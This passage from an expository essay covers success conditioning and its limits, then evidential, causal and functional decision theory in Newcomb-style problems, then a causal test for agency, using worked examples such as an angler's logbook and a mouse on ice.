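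We can check this for the angler. If the nephew uses worms with probability x, he succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.4x, and his distance from his aunt's policy is 4(x − 0.5)². Raising x always improves his chance of success, but if the distance can be at most 0.25, the highest x he can choose is 0.75, the proportion he copied. The neighbour's policy, x = 1, is at a distance of 1.

This measure of distance severely limits the use of actions that the old policy rarely took. Suppose the angler uses maggots on one morning in 10,000 and they always work, while her usual bait works 10% of the time. A copier would use maggots on about ten mornings in 10,000. An optimiser who knew the success rates would use them every morning.

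Russo sees an advantage in this caution. When success conditioning fails, it leaves the policy almost unchanged, which a developer can detect by comparing the old and new policies, without running new trials.

### "Counting on luck"

From 2019 onwards, several groups trained systems to predict which action had come before a given score, then had them choose actions by predicting what would come before a high score. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed that such systems can choose badly however much data they have.

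Their simplest example has three actions, which the recorded player takes equally often. One always pays 1, and the other two are gambles. One gamble pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Among the records with a payment of 1, two thirds come from the safe action and one third from this gamble. A system that copies the actions in those records receives an average of 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17, although always taking the safe action would have paid 1 every time.

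Paster and colleagues also tested the puzzle game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. A system conditioned on winning won about 57% of its games, and training it on all of the data instead of 5% did not help. Their own method won 81%. It groups the records so that a record's group depends on what the player did and not on which tiles appeared, then labels every record with its group's average score. In the angler's logbook, the groups would be mornings with worms, labelled 60%, and mornings with bread, labelled 20%. Because averaging removes the luck from the labels, a copier who asks for the highest label is in effect comparing the baits, and always uses worms, as the neighbour does.

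They prove that a copier can reliably reproduce a result only if selecting for it leaves the environment's responses to each action as likely as before. Selecting mornings with worms meets this condition, but selecting mornings with a catch does not, because the fish bite more often on those mornings than they usually do in response to the same actions.

Russo reinterprets the problem of counting on luck as a badly chosen definition of success. Yang and colleagues give an example in which a long shot pays 100 with a probability of 1%, so it averages 1, while a safe action always pays 10. If the records contain both equally often, the average payment is 5.5. A system that copies only the records with a payment of 100 will always take the long shot, which doubles its chance of getting 100 from 0.5% to 1% but lowers its average payment to 1. Copying improved the result it selected for, but the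 goal was a high average payment.

To select for the average payment instead, Russo would label each record a success with probability proportional to its payment. A payment of 100 always counts as a success, and a payment of 10 counts one time in ten. The long shot then succeeds 1% of the time and the safe action 10%, so ten of every eleven successes come from the safe action. Copying the successes raises the average payment from 5.5 to about 9.2.

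A cruder definition of success, which counts only scores above a threshold, sometimes works better than this faithful one. Russo describes a choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them score mostly near 0 or 1 and average 0.5, while the last steadily scores about 0.9. A fairly high threshold favours the steady action, and copying the successes then improves the average more than faithful labelling does. If the threshold is too high, only the erratic actions reach it, and copying them lowers the average below its starting point.

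Each account correctly explains a different loss. The nephew had a good definition of success, and luck still explains why he catches a fish on only 50% of mornings. But luck alone can't explain why the system conditioned on a payment of 100 did worse than the records it learned from. For that to happen, the system also had to select for something other than the average payment.

### When something else caused the success

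Russo's guarantee assumes that the old policy's choices depended only on the recorded situation and on chance. The angler satisfies this because she tosses a coin. If she had instead used worms whenever she saw fish jumping, and never recorded the jumping, worms would look better in her logbook than they are.

*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) describes this problem for systems that learn from old data. An unmeasured confounder affects both the action and the reward but is missing from the records, so conditioning on an action can give a different success rate from intervening on it.

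The weather forecaster example shows how badly copying can go wrong. A farmer who counts rainy days as successes sees that the forecaster had predicted rain on 74% of them, so he has rain announced on 74% of all days. If he mistakes this association for an effect, he will calculate an action-influence of about 0.23 using Russo's formula and expect rain on 61.5% of days, but it will still rain on 50%.

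If the farmer also had the pressure readings, he could avoid the mistake. At either pressure, rain is equally likely after both forecasts, so the action-influence is zero and there is nothing to copy. (Evidential decision theory, which judges an action by how probable a good outcome is given that action, faces a related objection.)

Success conditioning can improve an outcome only to the extent that the recorded actions influenced it. Selecting the successful records doesn't show whether those actions had any influence.

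### Repeating the selection

The nephew can keep a logbook too, and someone else can copy what he did on his successful mornings. Worms succeed three times as often as bread, so each round of copying triples the ratio of worms to bread.

| Rounds of copying | Ratio of worms to bread | Mornings with worms | Mornings with a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 50% |
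| 2 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 56% |
| 3 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 58.6% |

The success rate approaches the neighbour's 60%, and after ten rounds it is within a thousandth of a percentage point. For two actions that start out equally common, with success rates p and q, the success rate after k rounds is (pᵏ⁺¹ + qᵏ⁺¹) / (pᵏ + qᵏ). As k grows, the terms with the larger rate dominate both sums.

Russo left open whether repeated success conditioning always reaches the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, proved that it does for a broad class of problems with finitely many situations and actions. Their theorem assumes exact success rates, not estimates from a limited number of trials. It also requires every policy to have a finite, well-defined value, which excludes, for example, tasks where a policy can loop forever and keep accumulating rewards.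 The starting policy must have some chance of earning a reward from every situation before the task ends. Under these conditions, the process approaches the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes takes.

Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, had already proved convergence for a method with the same update. They assumed that every reward is positive and that the starting policy has some chance of taking each action. Brun and Sun add explicit upper limits on the number of rounds the process needs.

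Repeatedly copying successes can take many rounds. With the two slot machines, each round raises the ratio of plays on the better machine to plays on the worse by only 2%, so a line of copiers needs 230 rounds before they use the better machine 99% of the time. For a single choice like this, the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the accuracy required. In longer tasks where later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun's limit on the number of rounds grows as a power of the accuracy, and that power can be arbitrarily large. These are worst cases, and they note that typical problems may need fewer rounds. In such tasks, standard methods that calculate the value of each action and pick the best need a number of rounds that grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy.

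An action nobody has tried never appears in a successful record, so its probability stays at zero through every round. If maggots would have worked every morning but the angler never used them, her imitators won't use them either.

Natural selection without mutation has the same limitation and follows the same arithmetic, with the zebras' survival rates in place of the baits' success rates. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) matches this kind of selection with Bayes' rule term by term, with a type's fitness corresponding to the probability of the evidence under a hypothesis. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) also treats Bayesian updating as selection without new variation.

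Russo's identity also resembles a result in biology. In 1930 R. A. Fisher stated that the mean fitness of a population rises at a rate equal to the variance of its fitness. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) examines and revises this claim. In the zebra herd, where 80% of striped foals and 60% of plain ones survived, average survival rises from 70% to 71.4% in one generation. The relative increase is 0.02, which equals the variance in survival divided by the square of average survival.

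Repeating past successes can do harm when the records come from people with different goals. Suppose one angler wants trout and always uses worms, which catch trout on 60% of mornings and perch on 20%. Another wants perch and always uses bread, which catches perch on 60% of mornings and trout on 20%. A beginner who wants trout combines their equally long logbooks and keeps only the mornings when a trout was caught. Worms were the bait on 75% of those mornings. If she uses worms and bread in the same proportions, she catches trout on 50% of mornings, compared with the trout angler's 60%.

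*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) traces such losses to mixing behaviour aimed at different goals. In the paper's example, mixing lowers performance by more than selection raises it, for a net fall of 13%. The paper also proves that in some tasks performance gets worse with every round. The beginner can avoid the loss by using only the trout angler's logbook.

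### When copying becomes causal optimisation

Repeated copying becomes causal optimisation when the results of the copied actions help determine which actions people take next. Suppose the river changes after the third round, so that bread now works 60% of the time and worms 20%. Someone who keeps copying the old logbook will use worms on 96% of mornings and catch a fish on only 21%. If each person instead copies the latest successes, the ratio of worms to bread falls from 27:1 to 9:1, 3:1 and then 1:1 over three rounds, and in the fourth round bread becomes the more common bait. The neighbour could switch the next morning if he heard about the change.

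None of the copiers has to compare the baits. Bread takes over because it now produces more catches for the next person to copy. If the angler's relatives only tore the failures out of her logbook, she would keep tossing her coin however the river changed.

Russo also finds an exact connection with REINFORCE, a standard optimisation algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a policy in the direction that increases its success rate fastest. A learner that takes one small step towards imitating its successes moves in the same direction, so if it collects new records after every step, it is running REINFORCE. A full round of copying changes the policy more before the results are checked, but it can also shift behaviour towards actions that work. Further rounds with fresh results let the process correct itself and continue.

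The farmer can also correct his mistake about rain by collecting fresh results. He has rain announced on a random 74% of days, without looking at the pressure, so the announcements no longer share a cause with the weather. Half the days are rainy, whichever forecast is announced. When he selects the rainy days again, 74% of them have a forecast of rain, the same proportion as on all days. Copying those forecasts therefore changes nothing, and repeating the process does not bring more rain.

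## Choosing by correlation: Newcomb's problem and identical twins

The farmer who had rain announced mistook a correlation for an effect. In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, the person choosing knows that her choice cannot affect what she most wants, but many people think she should still act on the correlation between the two.

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a predictor examined her and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to one-box. In the version that MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor has been right in 99% of previous cases.

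If she conditions on her choice, she evaluates each option by considering only the people who chose it. Of those who took one box, 99% found the million, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Of those who took both, 1% found the million, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

Intervening gives a different answer. If someone grabbed her hand and made her take both boxes, the million would not vanish. Let p be the probability that it is there. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) illustrates this by retelling a story in which a friend can see into the opaque box through its open back but isn't allowed to speak. She knows he would advise her to take both boxes, whether he sees a million dollars or an empty box.

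Evidential decision theory compares actions by conditioning on them, while causal decision theory compares them by intervening. With these payoffs, the two theories give different answers whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks many people would still take only one.

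A realistic predictor of this modest kind could sort people by education, age or medical history, and predict that each person will do what most people in the same category did. But participants may guess the prediction. Neal discusses a story about a game show whose predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what is in it, so even an evidential chooser would take both. The theories conflict only if nothing the participant knows beforehand reveals the prediction.

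### The smoking lesion

In another well-known example, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, but smoking itself does not cause cancer. Susan would enjoy smoking, though she cares much more about avoiding cancer. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain.

We can reuse the weather record of 1,000 days as a record of 1,000 people by replacing low pressure with the lesion, a forecast of rain with smoking, and rain with cancer. Then 74% of smokers and 26% of non-smokers develop cancer. Suppose smoking is worth 1 to Susan and cancer is worth −10. If we condition on her choice, the expected value is 1 − 7.4 = −6.4 for smoking and −2.6 for abstaining, so she should abstain. If we treat her choice as an intervention, her chance of cancer is 50% either way, so the expected value is 1 − 5 = −4 for smoking and −5 for abstaining, and she should smoke.

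Defenders of evidential decision theory usually reply with the "tickle defence". Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by giving them a craving. Once Susan notices the craving, she already has the evidence of the lesion that smoking would have given her. Among people with the craving, those who smoke and those who resist get cancer equally often, so she may as well smoke. Causal decision theory gives the same answer, but the tickle defence reaches it without mentioning causes. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, points out that the defence amounts to conditioning on a variable that confounds the correlation between smoking and cancer.

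The defence fails if the lesion affects Susan's choice through something she cannot notice in advance. Neal imagines a world where everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows about the lesion, but people who have it tend to find causal decision theory convincing. Susan has no telltale craving, and learns which kind of person she is only by deciding. The philosopher Arif Ahmed had called such a lesion absurd, because a realistic one would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of its link with cancer. Neal answers that his story has no such people. Ellery Eells, another philosopher, had argued that a lesion could not change which rule a rational person follows. Neal replies that people who try hard to be rational still make mistakes, since one side in the decades-long argument over Newcomb's problem must be wrong.

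An evidential chooser could therefore conceivably give up smoking to avoid being the sort of person who gets cancer. Neal thinks she would be giving up a pleasure for no benefit. A committed evidential theorist could accept this, but would then have to explain why smoking is fine when the lesion works through a craving but foolish when it works through an argument.

### What each theory changes in the graph

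MacDermott and colleagues represent Newcomb's problem with a causal graph in which the decision D and the prediction P each have an arrow to the payoff U. They add mechanism variables, which fix how other variables respond to their causes. The mechanism variable for D is the decision rule, R. R has an arrow to D because the rule produces the decision. R also affects P through the predictor's method, because the predictor responds to the kind of chooser it has examined. No arrow connects D and P.

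An evidential chooser compares the values of E[U | D = d], the expected payoff given each decision. Learning D gives her evidence about R, and therefore about P and the money. A causal chooser compares the values of E[U | do(D = d)]. The intervention deletes the arrow from R to D, so her decision is no longer evidence about the prediction and affects only whether she gets the extra $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory leaves that arrow in place and intervenes on the decision rule instead. MacDermott and colleagues write the expected payoff from setting the rule as E[U | do(R = r)]. Changing R changes both the decision and the prediction, so a functional chooser takes one box. She calculates the same expected payoffs as the evidential chooser, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but she treats the prediction as something her rule affects, not only as something her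 decision is evidence about.

The two differ over smoking. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) adds the decision function to the graph and treats it as the only cause of the action. Changing the function's output changes whether Susan smokes but doesn't change her lesion, so a functional chooser smokes. The same holds in Neal's version, where the lesion usually influences the rule, because intervening on the rule removes that influence.

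In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the chooser to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees the million. Evidential and causal choosers both take everything they see, because they already know what the boxes contain. The predictor expects this, so they usually find the second box empty and average $11,000. If they could bind themselves in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever they saw the million, they would average $990,010. A functional chooser instead acts as she would have committed in advance to act, without adjusting her calculation to what she sees. MacDermott and colleagues call this property "updatelessness".

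MacDermott and colleagues avoid a paradox by wording the predictor's task so that the prediction depends on her decision rule, which exists before she sees anything, rather than on the decision itself. If the predictor simply had to predict whether she will take one box, and she decided to take one box only if the million was missing, any prediction would be wrong. Similarly, a mind that reverses what it observes has no consistent history in a world that copies its action.

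### Identical twins

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two computers run programs with identical source code. Each program can either send $1,000,000 to the other's account or put $1,000 in its own, and its only goal is to maximise its own balance. (The sums come from Neal's story about two embezzlers.) If both send, each gets $1,000,000. If neither sends, each gets $1,000. If only one sends, it gets nothing and the other gets $1,001,000. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that such a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the other player as the predictor.

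An evidential chooser sends the million, since its twin will do the same, and $1,000,000 is better than $1,000. A causal chooser keeps the $1,000, since that leaves it $1,000 richer whatever its twin does.

In the twin problem, a functional chooser's best choice depends on whether the intervention on the decision rule is physical, changing only one of the programs, or logical, changing both. The chooser does best by keeping the $1,000 if only one program changes, but sending is better by $999,000 if both do. Functional decision theory uses logical interventions. Choosing a rule instead of an action is enough to get the million in Newcomb's problem, but it produces cooperation between twins only if the intervention is also logical.

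| | What the chooser compares | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Actions, by conditioning | One box | Both boxes | Send |
| Causal | Actions, by physical intervention | Both boxes | Both boxes | Keep |
| Causal, but choosing a rule | Rules, by physical intervention | One box | One box | Keep |
| Functional | Rules, by logical intervention | One box | One box | Send |

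A functional chooser reasons as if its decision settled what the code does on both computers, although nothing passes between them. This logical intervention is different from a programmer editing the source code before it is copied to the two computers. Such an edit is an ordinary physical cause of what both programs do, and neither program makes it. By the time a program is deciding, its twin already has its own copy of the code.

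MacDermott and colleagues ask how each kind of chooser could find out the probabilities it needs. An evidential chooser can watch similar people face the same problem. A causal chooser needs an experiment that assigns actions at random, in a way the predictor could not have foreseen. An experimenter comparing decision rules by physical intervention would assign the rules at random instead of the actions. Nobody knows what experiment would measure the effect of a logical intervention, even in principle. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that conditioning on the decision rule would probably be an adequate substitute for logical intervention, because the two seem to recommend different actions only in problems that they think may not be well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

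Evidential cooperation doesn't require exact copies. Neal considers Alice, who knows nothing about her partner, Sue, except that they come from the same population. If Alice doesn't know how many people in that population cooperate, her own choice is one more piece of data. Suppose her knowledge is equivalent to having observed 18 people, half of whom cooperated. Cooperating raises her estimate of the chance that Sue will cooperate to 10 in 19, and defecting lowers it to 9 in 19. That difference is worth about $52,600 to her, far more than the $1,000 she gives up by cooperating. If her knowledge is equivalent to 1,000 observations, the difference is worth $999, and she should defect.

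This dependence on sample size is strange, because Sue is no more responsive to Alice in the first case than in the second. The two cases differ only in how much Alice still has to learn about people like herself.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that two-boxers should be richer if their choice is rational, yet they nearly always leave with a thousand dollars while one-boxers nearly always leave with a million. Two-boxers usually reply that the predictor gave them an empty box and they took the most money available, and that each one-boxer could have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

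Neal tests the argument with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. The predictor samples a population, then fills every opaque box if most people one-box and none if most people two-box. Suppose that 80% of people one-box in one town of 1,000, and 80% two-box in another town of the same size.

| | One-boxers | What each receives | Two-boxers | What each receives |
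|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 800 | $1,000,000 | 200 | $1,001,000 |
| Second town | 200 | $0 | 800 | $1,000 |
| Both towns | 1,000 | $800,000 on average | 1,000 | $201,000 on average |

One-boxers are much richer on average across both towns, but within each town two-boxers are richer by $1,000. A participant who doesn't know what most of her neighbours do, and who thinks she is typical, will expect to be rich if she one-boxes. But her choice is only evidence about which town she lives in. Two-boxers have the stronger argument here, because one-boxing doesn't move anyone to the first town.

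Neal draws the same conclusion about individual predictions that rely on categories. Someone who knew every causal link between her upbringing and the prediction would take both boxes, and Neal sees no reason why ignorance of them should change that. He compares this with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Pollock, in which a gene explains both the choice and the prediction. She would take both boxes whatever a genetic test showed, so she may as well take both without the test. Ahmed replies that the test changes the problem, because her choice is no longer evidence about the box once she has the result. This reply is consistent, but it commits an evidential chooser to some odd behaviour. If the predictor is 99% accurate and fills half the boxes, she should refuse a free look inside the opaque box. If she looked, she would take both boxes and average $501,000, compared with an average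 of $990,000 for taking only the opaque box without looking.

Much of the disagreement about which decision theory makes people richer arises because the comparison doesn't specify what varies. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) asks what people would earn on average if a policy-maker could get a whole population to follow one theory. Let Δ be the increase in the probability of a two-boxing prediction when everyone follows causal instead of evidential decision theory. People then earn more on average under evidential decision theory if Δ is greater than the small prize divided by the large one, a ratio of 0.001 here.

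If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, teaching people a decision theory won't change its predictions. Δ is then zero, and people taught causal decision theory earn $1,000 more. If the predictor also picks up signs of how people reason, such as eye movements or brain activity, Δ could be as high as 0.98 for a 99% predictor, in which case people taught evidential decision theory would earn $979,000 more. An evidential chooser uses the same threshold of 0.001, but applies it to the gap between the predictions for people who take one box and people who take both, which can be large even when Δ is zero.

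Sjölander's comparison can be used to decide what to teach a group, but that is not always what an individual member should do. If somebody persuaded the whole second town to one-box before the predictor took its sample, everyone there would get the million, whereas a single resident who switched to one-boxing on her own would lose $1,000.

### Whether the evidence survives deliberation

Perhaps acting on a correlation destroys it. Fernandes, in *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, gives the example of Tamsin, who usually takes her umbrella when she sees rain, so her taking it is evidence of rain. But suppose she takes it to make it rain. If she has already seen the weather, there is nothing left to deliberate about. If she hasn't, her taking the umbrella is no longer evidence of rain, because the two were connected by her looking out of the window.

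Fernandes builds an account of causation on this. Roughly, A causes B if deciding on A for the sake of B would be good evidence of B, provided the decider's other evidence leaves both her decision and B open. Correlations with the past usually fail this test because they depend on something the decider already has evidence of, such as what she has seen or what she craves. The account therefore doesn't count smoking as a cause of cancer in the ordinary smoking lesion problem.

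It doesn't solve Newcomb's problem, where the choice remains evidence of the prediction however carefully she deliberates. Fernandes sets such cases aside as unrealistic, and adds that they plausibly involve backwards causation. If so, one-boxers cause the million to be there. But the predictor who uses categories is fairly realistic. Fernandes's account requires a predictor accurate enough to settle what is in the box, and this one isn't, so it is a problem only for a version of the account that allows for probabilities. It is also hard to see what backwards causation would add, since pushing the chooser's hand towards the second box would still not empty the first.

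Another doubt is whether the twins are correlated. Richens, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has argued that two deterministic programs are not statistically correlated. Two events are correlated if the probability of both differs from the product of their separate probabilities. If each program is certain to send the million, all three probabilities are 1, so the probability of both equals the product. The outputs can be correlated only if they vary, and if they vary together, the programs must share a source of randomness. Two computers that each read out the same string of random bits are correlated, but only because somebody tossed a coin and copied the results to both, which makes the coin a common cause.

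Richens is right about the frequencies in repeated runs, but an evidential chooser uses probabilities to express its own uncertainty. A program that is still deliberating may give its twin a 50% chance of sending, then raise this to 100% once it finds itself sending. Richens grants that, in the example of the shared bits, seeing one output should change what one expects the other to be. So the objection doesn't defeat the evidential argument for cooperation. It does rule out treating the twins' agreement as a statistical pattern that an observer could detect by rerunning the same two programs, since their outputs would never vary.

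Vassend raises a problem that doesn't involve a predictor. Sometimes the best act is one that doesn't influence the outcome one wants, and according to Vassend evidential decision theory makes this impossible. Suppose a patient recovers 90% of the time if she rests, 70% of the time with one medicine and 60% with another. If she thinks she is equally likely to do any of the three, her overall chance of recovery is the average, about 73%. Learning that she will rest raises it to 90%, so resting counts as evidence that she will recover. An act that left the probability at the average could never be better than all the alternatives. A causal theorist can say that resting does nothing and the medicines do harm, which seems the natural description.

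On both theories, this patient should still rest. Vassend objects only to the reasons given for that choice, so the objection may not trouble someone who just wants good decisions. It matters more for telling optimisers from other things, because conditional probabilities alone don't distinguish doing something useful from leaving things as they were.

### Where the influence is

An evidential one-boxer responds to a fact outside herself, the correlation between choices and the opaque box's contents. If the predictor's accuracy fell to 50%, one-boxing would have an expected value of $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so she would switch. But her choice doesn't depend on what is actually in the box. If a thief secretly emptied it after the prediction, she would still take it and leave the $1,000.

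Whether she is bringing about the million depends on how the predictor works. If it uses categories, neither her decision nor her decision rule influences its prediction, so by one-boxing she gives up $1,000 and gains only evidence that the million is there. If it examines how she reasons, changing her rule before the examination would change the prediction. Her rule then causally influences the outcome, even though her decision doesn't, and a teacher who trains people to one-box so that they get the million is an ordinary causal optimiser. A two-boxer who converts only once she is in front of the boxes has changed her rule too late to affect the prediction.

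If the predictor is very accurate, even the decision itself may influence what is in the box. Neal argues that being right 99.99% of the time would require simulating a participant's thoughts in detail, and that the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. One-boxing costs the participant $1,000 if she is real, but causes the predictor to put in the million if she is the simulation. With even odds, and assuming that the simulated person wants the real one to be rich, one-boxing is better by half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000, or $499,500. Causal decision theory then also recommends one-boxing. The argument depends on a contested view of consciousness, but it shows how a correlation that looks acausal can involve ordinary causation.

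The twins are the hardest case to explain in this way. Neither program runs inside the other, and no physical change to one alters the other's decision. But if the process is the decision procedure that both computers run, then setting it from outside means changing both programs, which raises each balance from $1,000 to $1,000,000. The procedure therefore has ordinary causal influence through both computers. Functional decision theory has yet to justify why a program that controls only one of the payments should reason as though it controlled both.

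## A causal test for agency, and the cases it misses

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They turned this definition into a procedure that uses the results of experiments on a system to sort its variables into decisions, goals and everything else, without requiring anyone to know beforehand where the agents are.

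### A mouse on ice

The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that knows these odds chooses right, because that gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, while choosing left gets it with probability 0.30.

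A mouse that always turns right out of habit has the same causal graph as a mouse that chooses its direction to get the cheese. In both cases, the choice affects the mouse's position, which affects whether it gets the cheese. To tell the two mice apart, Kenton and colleagues give each variable a mechanism variable that determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule.

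An experimenter can change mechanisms as well as ordinary variables. If she puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.30 and choosing left with probability 0.70, so a mouse that knows about the change goes left. If she leaves the cheese's placement unchanged but makes the ice so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only 25% of the time, it should also choose left, in order to slide right. The graph therefore gets arrows from the cheese and position mechanisms to the decision rule. The habitual mouse goes right whatever she does, so its graph has no such arrows.

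These arrows run from later events to an earlier choice, which Kenton and colleagues note matches Garrabrant's idea of agency as the future influencing the past. The odds are set before the mouse moves, however, so nothing here actually influences the past.

The mouse also needs some way to find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining the same trial repeated many times. Changing a mechanism means changing it in every trial, so that the mouse can learn from earlier ones, and its decision rule is whatever it settles on. Changing an ordinary variable means interfering in a single trial after the learning is over, in a way the mouse cannot anticipate, such as by taking the cheese away. Similarly, the commuter responds to holes he finds in his umbrella at breakfast, but not to the bus that drenches him later.

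### Ends, means and mere responses

The mouse adjusts to the ice only because the ice affects its chances of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues use two conditions to separate goals from means, which we can call the end condition and the effect condition.

The end condition requires the decision rule to keep responding to a variable's mechanism even when that variable no longer affects anything else. The cheese meets this condition because nothing comes after it in the graph. The mouse's position does not, because if the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adjust to the ice and stops doing so.

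Under the effect condition, the decision rule must stop responding when the decision no longer affects anything. If the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese doesn't change its choice. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that meets both conditions "terminal". It runs from the mechanism of a goal, or "utility", to a decision rule. They treat all other variables as chance variables.

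A sponge stuffed into a pipe shows why the effect condition is necessary. If someone widens the pipe slightly, the sponge expands and still blocks it, almost as if it were trying to hold the water back. The sponge's size responds to how easily water gets past, and nothing comes after the flow of water in the graph, so the end condition holds. But suppose a plumber removes the sponge's effect on the flow, either by shutting off the tap or by fitting a pipe so wide that water always gets round. The sponge would still be larger in a wider pipe, even though its size no longer affected the flow, so it fails the effect condition.

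### Rocks, thermostats and their makers

A rock that happens to block a pipe doesn't respond at all. But suppose a plumber had picked the rock from a heap because it fitted. She would have picked a bigger rock for a wider pipe, and if the pipe had carried no water, she would have had no reason to prefer any size. The size of the rock in the pipe is then a decision with a goal, although the rock and the pipe may be exactly the same as before.

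Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a machine that cools the room when it is switched on. In a room at 10 °C, a thermostat set to 20 °C will keep the machine running as the room gets colder. The thermostat doesn't change its rule, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooling machine, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent.

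They treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the process is an agent. The finished policy generally isn't one, because it no longer adapts once training stops.

Zebras fit this pattern too. If flies came to prefer stripes, no foal would change its coat, but the lineage would adapt over generations as more foals were born plain. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between systems that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A species may grow warmer fur over thousands of years, whereas a person who notices the cold puts on a coat. The researchers propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts,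 which would make agency a matter of degree.

Including the process that created a system makes agency very common. A doormat would have been made of something else if bristles did not remove mud, and a spinal reflex would be different if pulling a hand away from a flame made burns worse. Kenton and colleagues concede that it may seem inconvenient to consider how a system came about, but they regard this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. This is reasonable as long as one keeps track of what is adapting. The doormat's makers respond to what doormats do, and it would be a mistake to expect the doormat itself to do so.

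The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a factory builds from it, and whether the readings are correct. A modeller who includes all three finds that the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. One who leaves out the blueprint finds that the thermometer itself is a decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. One who leaves out the readings finds that the designer chose the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer.

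*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) builds on this to argue that one plausible choice of variables can reveal an agent where another reveals none. For example, a model of the thermostat may reveal an agent or none, depending on whether it includes the thermostat's designers. The three modellers of the thermometer disagree less. They all find that somebody was aiming at something, but they don't all agree on which variable is the decision or which is the goal.

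### What the forecaster is aiming at

The weather forecaster depends on rain without influencing it, so she is a good test of whether the procedure can distinguish tracking an outcome from pursuing it. Suppose the weather station gives her a point for each correct forecast. She was right on 740 of the 1,000 recorded days. Suppose she now predicts rain whenever the pressure is low and dry weather whenever it is high, a rule that would have been right on 800 of those days.

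If the weather changed so that high pressure brought rain 80% of the time and low pressure 20%, her rule would be right on only 20% of days. Once she noticed, she would reverse it and be right on 80% of days again. Her rule therefore responds to the mechanism that produces rain, just as the mouse's rule responds to where the cheese is.

The end condition shows that rain is not her goal. If the station awarded points by tossing a coin, rain would no longer affect her score, and she would have no reason to reverse her forecasts when the weather changed. But her score meets both conditions. If the station started awarding points for wrong forecasts, she would forecast the opposite, and if her forecasts stopped affecting her score, she would no longer respond to how the station awards points. She is an agent who pursues accuracy and uses the weather as information.

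A barometer with "rain" painted at the low end of its dial could give the same forecasts, and they would be just as strongly correlated with rain on ordinary days. But it is not an agent, because it would still forecast rain at low pressure even if low pressure started to bring dry weather.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case in reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic system, one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic, and the critic's goal is for its ratings to match the actual rewards. The critic's rule responds to how actions change the world only because this affects the accuracy of its ratings, and in this respect the critic resembles the forecaster.

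The critic differs from the forecaster because the actor follows its ratings, so actor and critic together steer towards high rewards, although reward is not the goal of either. The forecaster would be in the critic's position if somebody seeded the clouds whenever she predicted rain. Kenton and colleagues observe that a coarser graph, with a single agent pursuing reward, is also accurate. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, explain when such a merger is legitimate. The simpler model has to be a valid abstraction of the detailed one, which means, roughly, that it preserves the causal relationships between the groups of variables it combines.

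### When a decision does not lead to its own payoff

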